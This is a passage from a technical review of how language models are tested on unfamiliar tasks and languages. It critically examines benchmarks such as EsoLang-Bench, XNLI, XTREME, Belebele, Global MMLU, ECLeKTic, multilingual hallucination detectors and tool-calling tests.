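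However, the further drop would not prove that rewording makes a model fail, because a model has more chances to fail on four prompts than on one. A model that passes all four repeats on 96% of prompts would pass only about 85% of families even if each family consisted of four unrelated prompts. Comparing the average score on seeds with the average score on variations would be a better test of rewording, but here the comparison would be biased. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five earlier models failed it at least once in four tries, so similar models will tend to score higher on the variations than on the seeds.

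A low family score shows that a model is unreliable on tasks it can often do. Both the seeds and the variations are new, so a low score is not a sign of contamination, as a gap between GSM8K and GSM1k can be. The score also needs to be compared with human performance. According to Faisal, people got 90.8% of answers right on a single attempt, which is below the leading models. At that accuracy, a person whose errors were independent would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time. The exam is even less relevant to the shop's text-only agent, because visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers.

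### Programs in rare languages

Because a new question can still come in a familiar form, Sharma and Chopra's EsoLang-Bench uses ordinary problems but changes the programming language. It has 80 problems at four levels of difficulty, from adding two integers to classic algorithms. Models have to solve them in five esoteric languages, which programmers design as puzzles, jokes or experiments. A Brainfuck program uses eight one-character commands to move along a row of cells and change their values. A Shakespeare program is a play in which compliments and insults set the values of variables. In principle, any algorithm that can be written in Python can also be written in each of the five languages.

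The model gets the language's documentation and a description of the problem. An interpreter then runs the model's program on six test inputs, and the problem counts as solved only if every output exactly matches the expected output. Sharma and Chopra tested five models and five ways of prompting them. The table gives the best result in each language and the number of public GitHub repositories tagged with that language.

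| Language | GitHub repositories | Problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 80 |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 80 |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 5 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 9 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2 |

The best score on the esoteric languages is 11%, a gap of 89 points, and models solved only problems from the easiest level. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the average by less than a point. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues on languages derived from Python, where examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. Interpreter feedback helped more than the three examples. With feedback and up to five attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved nine Befunge-98 problems instead of two, but the feedback also showed it the expected outputs of the tests used to score it.

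The Python baseline shows that the models could work out the algorithms. It does not show that unfamiliarity caused the whole gap, because the languages are also awkward on purpose, as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge. Adding two integers, a problem in their easiest group, takes only a plus sign in Python. A Brainfuck cell in this benchmark holds only 256 values, so to handle test inputs such as 999 + 1 and −50 + −25, the program has to read the numbers as characters, process the minus signs and carry digits from cell to cell. Even a programmer who knew Brainfuck well would find this much harder than the Python version.

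The scores also do not correspond to how rare the languages are. Models did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace, even though Befunge-98 has fewer repositories. Sharma and Chopra nevertheless put Whitespace among the three rarest languages and Befunge-98 among the better-resourced ones, and they use this grouping to explain why GPT-5.4 failed differently across languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs were valid but many computed the wrong thing, while in the other three languages 70% to 100% failed before they could run.

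Part of the zero score on Whitespace may come from the scoring software. Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning in Whitespace, and the language ignores all other characters. Yet according to the error analysis, the interpreter rejected programs containing visible characters.

A more informative control would be a language as rare as Brainfuck but as convenient as Python. The Python-derived languages come closer, but their resemblance to Python helps the model. A low score on EsoLang-Bench shows that a model cannot yet write working programs in these languages from their documentation, but without such a control, it is unclear how much of this is due to rarity.

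These results also predate the GPT-6 models. ARC-AGI-3, a different benchmark, tests whether models can learn the rules of abstract puzzle environments as they go. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 99.9% on it with a special OpenAI harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, so a low score on a novel task can depend heavily on the harness. EsoLang-Bench scores from the spring are therefore a poor guide to how well current models handle unfamiliar rules.

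Sharma and Chopra expect contamination to stay low because developers have no commercial reason to train on such languages. This argument was reasonable before the benchmark existed, but now that the problems and tests are public, a developer that wants a high score could generate any number of practice programs and check them with an interpreter.

### Choosing the training data

Researchers can avoid guessing about the training data if they select the data themselves. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, did this for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They fine-tuned two small open models on 30,000 worked solutions from MetaMathQA, a collection of 395,000 math questions with solutions, and tested them on GSM8K. For the reference score they drew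 the 30,000 at random. For the shifted scores they selected examples that differed from GSM8K in one of three respects:

- Topic, measured by the keywords of a question that are not among GSM8K's 20 most common ones. The number of new keywords is divided by the number of keywords in the two lists combined.
- Complexity, measured by how many standard deviations the number of solution steps lies from GSM8K's average.
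- Answer scale, measured as one minus the share of GSM8K answers of about the same size. If 40% of GSM8K's answers are of that size, the example gets 0.6.

This design changes the training data but keeps the test the same, so a drop in performance cannot come from harder test questions, whereas it could with BOSS and GLUE-X.

| Fine-tuning examples | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 64.4% |
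| Random sample | 39.1% | 79.2% |
| Unfamiliar topics | 37.5% | 78.6% |
| Unusual number of steps | 36.6% | 79.5% |
| Unusual answer sizes | 38.7% | 79.1% |

The shifts had almost no effect on Qwen. Llama's largest loss, 2.6 points under the complexity shift, clearly exceeds the variation between training runs, but its smaller losses do not. Liang and colleagues see the results as a sign that reasoning patterns carry over to new kinds of problems.

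The shifts were probably mild, though. MetaMathQA consists of questions rewritten from the training sets of GSM8K and another math benchmark, and Liang and colleagues call this a shift within one family of data. Their topic measure is also crude. It equals *n* / (20 + *n*) for a question with *n* new keywords, whatever else the question contains, so a question with six new keywords and six familiar ones scores higher (0.23) than one whose five keywords are all new (0.20).

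Qwen scored 64.4% before any fine-tuning, so it had already learned much of the task from data that Liang and colleagues did not control. Llama's results are more informative because it scored almost zero before fine-tuning.

Invented tasks give more control. Liang and colleagues created Atom-Task, in which a model applies a chain of operations to a string of Greek letters. For example, reversing αβγ and then duplicating each symbol gives γγββαα. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on short chains and tested it on longer ones, keeping the total number of training steps about the same.

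| Training | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step chains, with written steps | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three-step chains, with written steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three-step chains, final answer only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

Some decline is inevitable, because longer chains offer more chances to make a mistake. If each of nine steps fails 1% of the time, the probability that at least one fails is at most 9%. Liang and colleagues prove a similar bound for the loss that a model minimizes in training:

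expected loss on the final answer ≤ C × k × (sum of the expected losses on the single steps)

Here k is the number of tokens the model writes per step, and C is a constant that does not depend on the length of the chain. The bound does not require training on whole chains, so a model could in theory learn long tasks from single steps. If the test steps differ from the training steps, the bound on the model's loss gains an extra term for each step, which reflects how much the loss can differ between the two distributions.

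Such a difference probably explains much of the decline. If steps were as reliable in long chains as in short ones, the model trained on single steps would have completed at least 0.918³, or 77%, of the nine-step chains, but it completed 22%. In a long chain, the model reads a longer list of remaining operations than it saw in training, and repeated duplication also makes the strings longer. A low score on long chains can therefore come from unfamiliar or longer inputs, even when the model has learned every operation.

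The format of the written steps also matters. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues left one operation at a time out of the multi-step training chains and taught it only in single steps. The models completed 85% of seven-step chains on average. When the written steps did not record the current input and the remaining operations in full, the average fell to 68%.

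## The same task in another language

A test in a new language can keep the task more constant than most tests of new domains, because translators can reuse the same questions. Researchers run such tests in two ways. In zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, they fine-tune a model on English examples of a task and then test it in other languages, so they know the fine-tuning included no examples in those languages. In parallel testing, they ask a general-purpose model the same questions in many languages without fine-tuning it. They then can't be sure that anything was held out, because the model's training data may include the language, the task and even the test questions.

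### Zero-shot transfer from English

The standard early test was *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018), which extended the natural language inference dataset MNLI. Conneau and colleagues collected 7,500 new English pairs and hired translators to put them into 14 other languages, including Swahili and Urdu. Models were trained on MNLI's English pairs and tested in all 15 languages. The translated pairs kept the English answers, so Conneau and colleagues checked whether translation had changed any. Bilingual annotators who relabeled samples of 100 pairs recovered the agreed answer for 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones, a difference that could easily be chance. French is an easy case, though, and in one Chinese pair "upright" had become "sitting upright", which contradicts "standing" instead of following from it.

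Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020), in *XTREME*, combined XNLI with eight other tasks and covered 40 languages in total. They reported a transfer gap, which is the generalization gap with English as the reference:

transfer gap = score on the English test set − average score on the other languages

For a single language, its own score replaces the average. XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, got 88.7% of XNLI's English pairs right and 71.2% of the Swahili ones:

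88.7 − 71.2 = 17.5 points

The 17.5-point drop from English (88.7%) to Swahili is a relative drop of about 20%. The average score over all 14 languages was 78.6%, about 10 points below English, and the gap ranged from 5 points in Spanish to 17.5 in Swahili. An older model, mBERT, scored 80.8% in English but only 49.7% in Swahili, where guessing would get about 33%.

The formula works best with a parallel test set, in which every language has the same questions. Some XTREME tasks use texts collected separately in each language, and Hu and colleagues warn that their scores are not directly comparable. For example, they suspect that models did well in Finnish and Indonesian on one question-answering task because the Wikipedia passages in those languages were simpler.

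A model with a large transfer gap may still be capable of the task in the other language. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT on English to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, it averaged 71.5 across languages. With 1,000 examples in each target language instead, it averaged 87.6, so much of the loss came from the lack of examples in those languages. Ruder, Constant and colleagues (2021), in *XTREME-R*, likewise attribute the remaining gap on several tasks partly to fine-tuning on English. For the shop, a few hundred labeled Swahili requests might help more than a better model.

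Ruder and colleagues also report that the best average score on XTREME had risen from 55.8 to 81.4 by April 2021. Most of the gain came from retrieval tasks, in which a model must find the translation of a sentence among many candidates. Scores on those tasks rose from 47.7 to 92.7, while scores on question answering and word labeling improved only slightly. Their successor benchmark, XTREME-R, drops two of the easier tasks, adds three harder ones and covers 50 languages.

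### Other languages in "English" training data

Zero-shot here means that the model was given no examples of the task in the target language. Both mBERT and XLM-R were pretrained on text in about 100 languages, and mBERT's XNLI scores correlated strongly with the number of Wikipedia articles in each language (0.79, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). Models pretrained only on English seemed to offer a stricter test, and some transferred to other languages surprisingly well.

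Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found that models described as English had also been trained on text in other languages. They ran a language classifier line by line over six common collections of "English" text and estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens in other languages. Such text made up only 0.78% of RoBERTa's pretraining data, but the more text RoBERTa was trained on in a language, the better it labeled words in that language. The correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.67, depending on model size and test method. A language's similarity to English correlated less strongly with the scores.

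The token counts are estimates, since the classifier makes mistakes. In a collection of stories, about a quarter of the sampled lines it had marked as non-English were in English, often bits of dialogue. The correlations also do not prove that the non-English text caused the transfer. Blevins and Zettlemoyer suggest retraining the models on verifiably English text, but doubt that anyone can clean a web-sized collection so thoroughly. Researchers should therefore search the pretraining data for a language before calling it "unseen".

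### How translation widens the gap

XNLI's translators translated the two sentences of each pair separately, to avoid adding context from one to the other. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) showed that this unintentionally made the test harder. A word that appears in both sentences may be translated differently each time, so the translated sentences tend to share fewer words. Models trained on MNLI treat shared words as a sign that the first sentence implies the second. XLM-R predicted "implies" for 32% of the English pairs but only 27% of the translated ones, although the correct share is one third in every language.

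To measure the effect, Artetxe and colleagues machine-translated the training set into Finnish, which is not one of XNLI's languages, and fine-tuned XLM-R on the result. Its average score on XNLI's 14 languages other than English rose from 80.4% to 82.9%, while its English score stayed at about 90%. The transfer gap shrank from 10.0 points to 7.3 on average, and from 17.6 to 13.7 in Swahili. Translating the training set into Finnish and back into English raised the scores on other languages about as much, so the gain did not depend on training in Finnish. The model seems to have benefited from training on translated text, whatever the language.

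Artetxe and colleagues then reversed the direction of translation. Native speakers wrote 2,490 sentence pairs in Spanish, and professional translators put them into English. The table gives the scores of XLM-R fine-tuned on the original English training set.

| Test set | English | Spanish | English minus Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, written in English | 90.5% | 85.5% | 5.0 |
| New set, written in Spanish | 77.5% | 81.0% | −3.5 |

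The model did better in whichever language the questions were originally written in. If translation lowers the score by the same number of points in both directions, it lowers it by (5.0 + 3.5)/2, or 4.25 points, and only 0.75 points of the gap on XNLI are due to Spanish itself. This is a rough estimate, because the two sets contain different texts. Spanish is also an easy language for XLM-R, and most of the gap in Swahili remained after the Finnish training.

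The artifact depends on how the translators work. In two question-answering tests, the translators saw the relevant text while translating each question, and training on translated text made little difference to XLM-R's scores. Artetxe and colleagues recommend translating whole documents, writing the questions separately in each language, or writing them in a language other than English and translating them into the others, including English.

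### The same questions for a general-purpose model

Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *The Belebele Benchmark*, used the first of these approaches on a large scale. Belebele has the same 900 multiple-choice questions about short passages in each of 122 language variants, which cover 115 languages, some of them in two scripts. Random guessing would get 25% of the questions right. People did all the translation, and they could see the translated passage while they translated its questions. Bandarkar and colleagues tested both fine-tuned and prompted models, so the two procedures can be compared on the same test.

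| Model | English | Average of the other variants | Gap | Variants at 50% or more | Variants at 70% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, fine-tuned on English | 76.2% | 53.8% | 22.4 | 64.8% | 15.6% |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned on translated training sets | 78.7% | 58.8% | 19.9 | 69.7% | 36.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, instructions only | 87.7% | 50.7% | 37.0 | 44.2% | 29.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, five English examples | 90.9% | 47.7% | 43.2 | 38.5% | 26.2% |

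The large prompted models beat XLM-R, whose pretraining data were more evenly balanced between languages, in English but scored lower on average in the other variants. The average again gives an incomplete picture, because GPT-3.5 Turbo scored below XLM-R overall but reached 70% in nearly twice as many variants as the English-tuned XLM-R. A business serving one of those languages might have been better off with GPT-3.5 Turbo. These models are long out of date, so the comparison is useful mainly for showing how to read such tables.

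One of the prompted models in the same experiment, BLOOMZ, had already seen part of the test. Belebele's passages come from FLORES-200, a dataset for evaluating machine translation, and BLOOMZ's developers had fine-tuned the model on FLORES data. Bandarkar and colleagues note that this gave BLOOMZ an unfair advantage.

### Questions about American law, asked in Swahili

Belebele's passages contain the facts needed to answer its questions. Knowledge tests have no such passages, so their translations keep whatever background knowledge the question writers took for granted. Developers often use machine translations of MMLU, which includes sections on US history and US law. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) asked annotators whether answering each of 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each of the 57 subjects, took knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. At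 least three people judged each question.

By majority vote, annotators judged that 28% of the MMLU questions they labelled required cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. The share ranged from about 3% in science and technology to 68% in the humanities. Of the questions that needed regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Singh and colleagues published a version of MMLU in 42 languages with these labels, so that researchers can report separate scores for questions that need such knowledge and questions that don't.

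The labels affect how to interpret a transfer gap more than how to calculate it. A question about American contract law covers the same content in English and in Swahili, so the gap still shows how much the model's score drops when the language changes. (Whether a model can use a fact in one language that it learned in another is a separate problem.) But a high Swahili score would show that the model can answer questions about American law, which few Swahili speakers are likely to ask about.

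Singh and colleagues report that culture also affects the ranking of models. They ranked 14 models on the full sample and on its two parts. Compared with the full-sample ranking, an average of 5.7 ranks changed on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.4 on the neutral ones. This comparison probably overstates the role of culture. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full sample, so their ranking was bound to resemble the overall one. The sensitive part is smaller, which makes its rankings noisier. In addition, 56% of its questions come from the humanities, compared with 10% of the neutral ones, so a model that is weak in philosophy could lose several places for that reason alone.

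The quality of translation varies too. Professionals translated or edited the text for 14 languages, volunteers worked on 11, and 16 have only machine translations. Singh and colleagues found notable differences between scores on human and machine translations, so a low score in a machine-translated language partly reflects the quality of the translation software. Xuan, Yang and colleagues published *MMLU-ProX* (2025), a similar multilingual benchmark for more advanced models.

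### Detectors of false answers, trained on English

Zero-shot transfer is still the relevant test when someone trains a small model for a special purpose. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (January 2026), Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues applied it to software that flags hallucinations, which are false answers that a language model presents as facts. They used four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and five languages: English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. In one of the five tasks, Capitals, the model must name the capital of a place, such as Irion County in Texas.

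The method has four steps:

1. The language model answers a question, and the researchers count the answer as correct if it contains the reference answer.
2. They record the model's internal state as it produces the first token of the answer.
3. They train a small neural network to predict from this state whether the answer is correct, using 80% of the questions.
4. They test the network on the other 20%, either in the same language or in a different one.

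The language models did worse outside English. Their average accuracy on Capitals was 77% in English and fell by a relative 17% in German, 58% in Hindi, 64% in Bengali and 66% in Urdu. The detectors' performance depended on the language they were trained on. The table gives approximate AUROC scores (multiplied by 100, so 50 is chance) on Capitals for detectors that read the model's attention patterns. The English-trained detectors scored 80 in English.

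| Detector trained on | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 62 | 54 | 56 | 52 |
| The test language | 74 | 70 | 71 | 70 |
| All five languages together | 72 | 68 | 71 | 67 |

Datta and colleagues report the first row as relative drops of 22% to 35%, which makes the failure look milder than it is. Random guessing would score 50, so even a fall from 80 to chance level is a drop of only 37.5%. With a 35% drop in Urdu, the detector loses nearly all of its advantage over guessing. For the smallest of the four language models, the English-trained detector scored about 41 in Urdu, worse than guessing.

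The paper's main conclusion, that detectors hold up much better than the models they monitor, applies to detectors trained on data in the test language. These detectors keep most of their ability to spot errors even where the model gets most answers wrong. The model's internal state therefore contains a usable signal in Urdu, but it differs from the English signal. A company that tuned its detector on English conversations and then opened a service in Pakistan could unknowingly have almost no protection against errors.

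The losses were smaller on multiple-choice questions from Global MMLU, at 9% in German and about 20% in Hindi and Bengali. One possible reason is that the answer's first token is a letter from A to D in every language, so the internal states are more similar across languages. On Capitals, the answer starts with part of a name, often in another script.

Some of the measured gap on Capitals comes from the scoring. Datta and colleagues translated the questions with GPT-4o-mini, and native or intermediate speakers judged about 90% of a sample to be correct. Most of the errors were typing mistakes or variant spellings of names. An answer had to contain the reference spelling, so a model that gave the right town in another acceptable spelling got no credit. A manual check found that this rule graded more than 95% of English answers accurately, but only 88% of answers in the other languages. Such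 errors could explain some of the drop in accuracy, but not a drop of two thirds.

Tokenization is another possible cause. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. It usually produces more tokens for languages that were rare in its training data. Blevins and Zettlemoyer report that an average Basque word takes 1.78 tokens with XLM-R's tokenizer and 2.59 with RoBERTa's. A longer sequence takes more computation, fills more of the model's context window, and costs more where a provider charges by the token. Datta and colleagues found lower accuracy in languages with more tokens per byte, but those languages also have less training data, so the tokenizer may not be the cause. Training a model on the same text with a better tokenizer would separate the two causes.

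### Kazakh and Mongolian

*Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) reports a small parallel test, run in March 2026, of stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The test has 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian, with human translations. Thirty questions test facts, reasoning and technical knowledge, ten concern Kazakh culture, and ten concern Mongolian culture. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers for accuracy, fluency and completeness using an answer sheet. Answers in the wrong language got no points for fluency.

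The eight models averaged 90.7% in English, 76.9% in Kazakh (13.8 points lower) and 74.0% in Mongolian (16.7 points lower). These averages depend heavily on a single model.

| Group | English | Kazakh | Gap | Mongolian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models trained mainly on English | 92.2% | 88.2% | 4.0 | 87.3% | 4.9 |
| Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2% | 79.2% | 12.0 | 75.3% | 15.9 |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3% | 15.7% | 66.6 | 4.7% | 77.6 |
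| All eight | 90.7% | 76.9% | 13.8 | 74.0% | 16.7 |
| All except Aya Expanse | 91.9% | 85.6% | 6.3 | 83.9% | 8.0 |

Aya Expanse often answered in Kyrgyz when the question was in Kazakh, and its Mongolian was garbled. Leaving out this model cuts both gaps by more than half. The average therefore makes the typical model look worse than it is, whereas the average XNLI score made Swahili look better. A gap of 4 points is also just two questions out of 50, so the test is too small to measure precisely how far the leading models trail in Kazakh.

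Beibitkhan emphasizes that the models stayed fluent while making more factual errors, which could mislead readers. The scores support this only weakly, because in Kazakh fluency fell by 11 points, almost as much as accuracy, which fell by 13. Some of the fluency loss came from Aya Expanse answering in the wrong language. Beibitkhan also does not report a comparison with human graders, so it is unclear how well the grading model judges Kazakh and Mongolian.

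As a remedy, Beibitkhan told the models to translate each question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. This raised the scores of Qwen3 and DeepSeek by about 2 points in Kazakh and 4 in Mongolian. The five English-centered models lost about a point, perhaps because they already rely on English internally. Answering directly took 14.6 seconds in Kazakh and 25.0 in Mongolian, compared with 7.3 in English, even though the Kazakh and Mongolian answers had far fewer words. Less efficient tokenization may be part of the reason, but response times also depend on how busy the servers are.

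### Coverage in late 2026

The models in Beibitkhan's test have since been replaced, but developers' own reports are an unreliable guide to how the gap has changed. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 35% gave no results on any multilingual test. The others reported so few tests in common that a table of models against datasets would be 93% empty. None of the eight closed models came with a breakdown of training data by language, and only four of the 23 releases included multilingual safety tests.

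The review, from October 2026, also covers 51 benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues call the coverage wide but thin. The ten best-resourced languages each have tests in a median of 14 out of 15 categories of task, while most of the 160 least-resourced ones have tests in only one to three, typically translation or sentiment. Many languages appear in a single dataset, so nobody can check the result against another test. (The review puts their share at 36% but also counts 48 of the 219, which would be 22%.)

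If each language of each dataset counts as one test, 56% of the tests are translations from English, 36% were written in the language itself, and the rest are partial adaptations. Natively written tests are most common for the languages of sub-Saharan Africa, where researchers have built several collections from scratch. INCLUDE tests knowledge with exam questions written in the local language, which avoid translated phrasing and are more likely to cover what people in a country learn.

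However, the questions in native exams differ between languages, and their difficulty probably does too, so these exams cannot be used to measure a transfer gap. The shop has the same choice. It could translate its English test requests into Swahili to measure how much the agent loses from the change of language, or use a sample of real Swahili messages to estimate how many of its Swahili-speaking customers the agent can help.

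Uppadhyay and colleagues also checked nine datasets for contamination, using seven recent models. They had a model paraphrase every question in nine ways and tested whether each of the seven models did significantly better on the original wording. This happened for 67.9% of model-language pairs on PAWS-X, an older paraphrase test from XTREME, but for 1.7% on Global MMLU and 1.0% on INCLUDE. Their threshold would flag about 5% of clean pairs by chance, so the rates for Global MMLU and INCLUDE are not evidence of contamination.

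A second check is more relevant to the transfer gap. Each model had to pick the original wording of a question from a set that included altered copies, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On PAWS-X, the models recognized 47.6% of the English originals and 30.1% of those in other languages. If they have memorized more of the English version, part of the transfer gap comes from contamination. But GPT-4.1 wrote the altered copies, and its edits were less reliable in some languages. Where the copies were too similar to the original, a model would score near chance even if it had seen the test, so the lower scores outside English may partly reflect a weaker check.

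## Knowledge transfer and tool use across languages

A parallel test can show that a model answers a question correctly in both English and Swahili, but not where its Swahili answer comes from. The fact may have been in the model's Swahili training text, or the model may have learned it from English text and transferred it. The difference matters when a fact is available in only one language. When the shop trains a model on its English help pages, customers who write in Swahili benefit only if the model transfers what it learned.

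Researchers have tried to measure transfer by asking about facts that probably appear in only one language in a model's training data, and by teaching a model new facts in a single language. Neither of the two benchmarks below covers Swahili, so they are only indirect evidence about the shop's customers.

### Facts found in a single Wikipedia

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, used gaps in Wikipedia to find facts that are familiar in one language and obscure in others. For example, only the German Wikipedia has an article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. If a model can name Meister when the question is in Hindi, it has probably transferred the fact from German. They built the test in four steps:

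1. For each of 12 languages, they sampled 100 articles with no equivalent in the other 11. Each article needed at least 200 characters and 100 views in 2023.
2. Google's Gemini model wrote a question and answer based on the article's first ten sentences.
3. Annotators removed questions about general knowledge and added missing context. A Hebrew question about "Survivor", for instance, became one about the Israeli version of the show.
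4. Software translated each question into the other 11 languages, and people corrected the translations.

This produced 384 questions, or 4,608 counting every language version. The model under test sees only the question, while the model that grades its answer also sees the article. Goldman and colleagues report two scores:

overall success = answers correct in both the source and the target language ÷ all answers

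transfer score = answers correct in both ÷ answers correct in the source language

Dividing the first score by the second gives the share of questions that a model can answer in the source language.

| Model | Overall success | Transfer score | Correct in the source language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% | 22% |
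| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 23.5% | 12% |

These models are now old, but the table shows why both scores are necessary. Even Gemini 2.0 Pro failed on about a third of the questions in their original language, so much of its low overall success is unrelated to transfer. Its transfer score may also be slightly too high. Transfer is perfect by definition when the source and target languages are the same, as they are in a twelfth of the 4,608 cases. If the average includes these cases, transfer between different languages is closer to 62%.

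The method assumes that the fact appeared rarely or never in the model's training data in the target language. A missing Wikipedia article is only a rough sign of that, since the fact may appear elsewhere on the web. This could help explain why Gemini 2.0 Pro's average transfer score was 78.6% from Hindi but only 59.6% into Hindi. People write a great deal about India in English, so the training data may have included some of the "Hindi" facts in English too.

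Scores for individual pairs ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian), although the German set has only 16 questions. Transfer was easier between languages that share a script. Indonesian is unrelated to the European languages in the test but uses the Latin alphabet, and its scores were similar to theirs.

In the Qwen 2.5 family, overall success kept rising with model size up to the largest model, which has over 70 billion parameters. The transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters and then gained only about seven more points. The largest models recalled more facts, but transferred only a slightly larger share of them across languages.

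Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash hints. Telling it to use its knowledge from other languages raised its transfer score only from 62.3% to 64.4%. Naming the right language raised it to 70.0%, adding the title of the article to 75.8%, and supplying the text in the source language to 96.0%. The model could use a text in another language when given one, but had trouble recalling facts it had learned in another language. This is a reason for the shop to put the English help pages in the agent's prompt instead of relying on training.

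### New facts taught in one language

Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCLKTBench*, controlled the exposure directly. They collected films, music videos and sports matches from at least six months after a model's training cutoff, to allow for trailers and other early publicity. They asked the model to summarize each item and discarded any item for which it gave correct facts. For the rest, GPT-4o-mini used a source document to write multiple-choice questions, such as what the final score of a baseball game was, and translated the documents and questions. The researchers then trained the model further on the documents in one language and tested it in the others.

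The published test has 316 questions about 80 items, in English, French, Spanish, Japanese and Mandarin. Guo and colleagues used the same two scores as Goldman and colleagues, so we can compare the results of four models evaluated on both tests.

| Model | Transfer score, ECLeKTic | Transfer score, LiveCLKTBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.3% | 73.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 38.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.5% | 74.7% |
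| OLMo 2 7B | 17.2% | 56.7% |

Qwen has the highest score of the four on one test and the second lowest on the other, so a model's transfer score depends on the test. Scores are probably higher on LiveCLKTBench partly because its questions have four options, whereas ECLeKTic requires the model to produce the answer itself. The models had also just studied the relevant documents for LiveCLKTBench.

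A model can answer correctly in the target language by guessing, although Guo and colleagues write that a correct answer there can come only from transfer. Random guessing would get 25% right, and a sensible guess may do better on some questions, such as which theme recurs in a song's lyrics. If the model makes the same plausible guess in both languages, it gets credit for transfer. A lucky random guess in the source language makes transfer look worse, because the model will usually fail to repeat it in the target language. Testing each model before the additional training would show how much it can guess, but the results include no such baseline.

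The patterns across languages broadly agree with ECLeKTic's results. Transfer was weaker for Japanese and Mandarin than among the three European languages, and often weaker from English to Japanese than from Japanese to English. Larger models did better, with diminishing gains, except on music, where scores were already high. Guo and colleagues had to train every model they tested, so they used only open ones. ECLeKTic's approach also works for closed models, but it can't guarantee that a fact was new in the target language.

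### The right tool with the wrong argument

An agent also has to act on what it understands. It can misread the request, choose the wrong tool, fill in an argument wrongly, or reply in the wrong language.

Suppose a customer asks in Swahili to change the shirt in an order to red ("nyekundu") and have it sent to Mtaa wa Uhuru, a street whose name means "Freedom Street". The shop's stock system lists colors in English, but the courier needs the address as local people write it. The correct call is therefore `modify_order` with `color: "red"` and `street: "Mtaa wa Uhuru"`.

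An agent that copies both the color and the street name from the message will choose the right tool but enter `color: "nyekundu"` (Swahili for "red"), which the stock system doesn't recognize. An agent that translates both will get the color right but enter `street: "Freedom Street"`. This error is worse, because the tool may accept the address and the parcel then gets lost. The right language depends on the argument, so the tool schema should specify the language for each one.

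Two benchmarks from 2026 instead use general rules that conflict with each other. Both build on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a popular and mostly English test of tool calls. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) expect argument values in the user's language unless the tool requires another. When a Spanish speaker asks to add "pan sin gluten" to an order, `item: "gluten-free bread"` counts as an error. In *Lost in Execution*, Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026) assume that all tools need English values, so the same answer would be correct. An agent trained to follow one rule would therefore lose points on the other benchmark even if it understood users equally well.

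Chauhan and colleagues score each call in stages, and a call passes a stage only if it has passed all the earlier ones. On one of their two test sets, Qwen2.5-14B produced these results before any additional training:

| Stage | Calls that pass |
|---|---|
| The model recognizes that it needs a tool | 99.6% |
| It chooses the right tool | 91.5% |
| It includes all the required arguments | 91.5% |
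| The text values are in the right language | 52.3% |
| The whole call is correct | 32.3% |

The largest loss, 39 points, occurs at the language stage. But these figures do not measure how common such errors are in ordinary use, because Chauhan and colleagues kept only the turns in which translation had changed a value or a baseline model had used the wrong language. These 832 turns make up about 16% of the dataset. Selecting for failure makes the gap larger, as it does in BOSS.

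Fine-tuning on Spanish examples raised the share of calls that passed the language stage to 79.1%, and of fully correct calls to 67.4%. The improvement partly carried over to languages without training examples. On the second test set, whose tools had little overlap with those in training, the average for Italian, Dutch and French at the language stage rose from 45.6% to 57.9%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good calls, reached a similar average of 57.7%, but it raised the Dutch score slightly, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it. Chauhan and colleagues write that reinforcement learning generalized better across languages, though the averages don't show this advantage.

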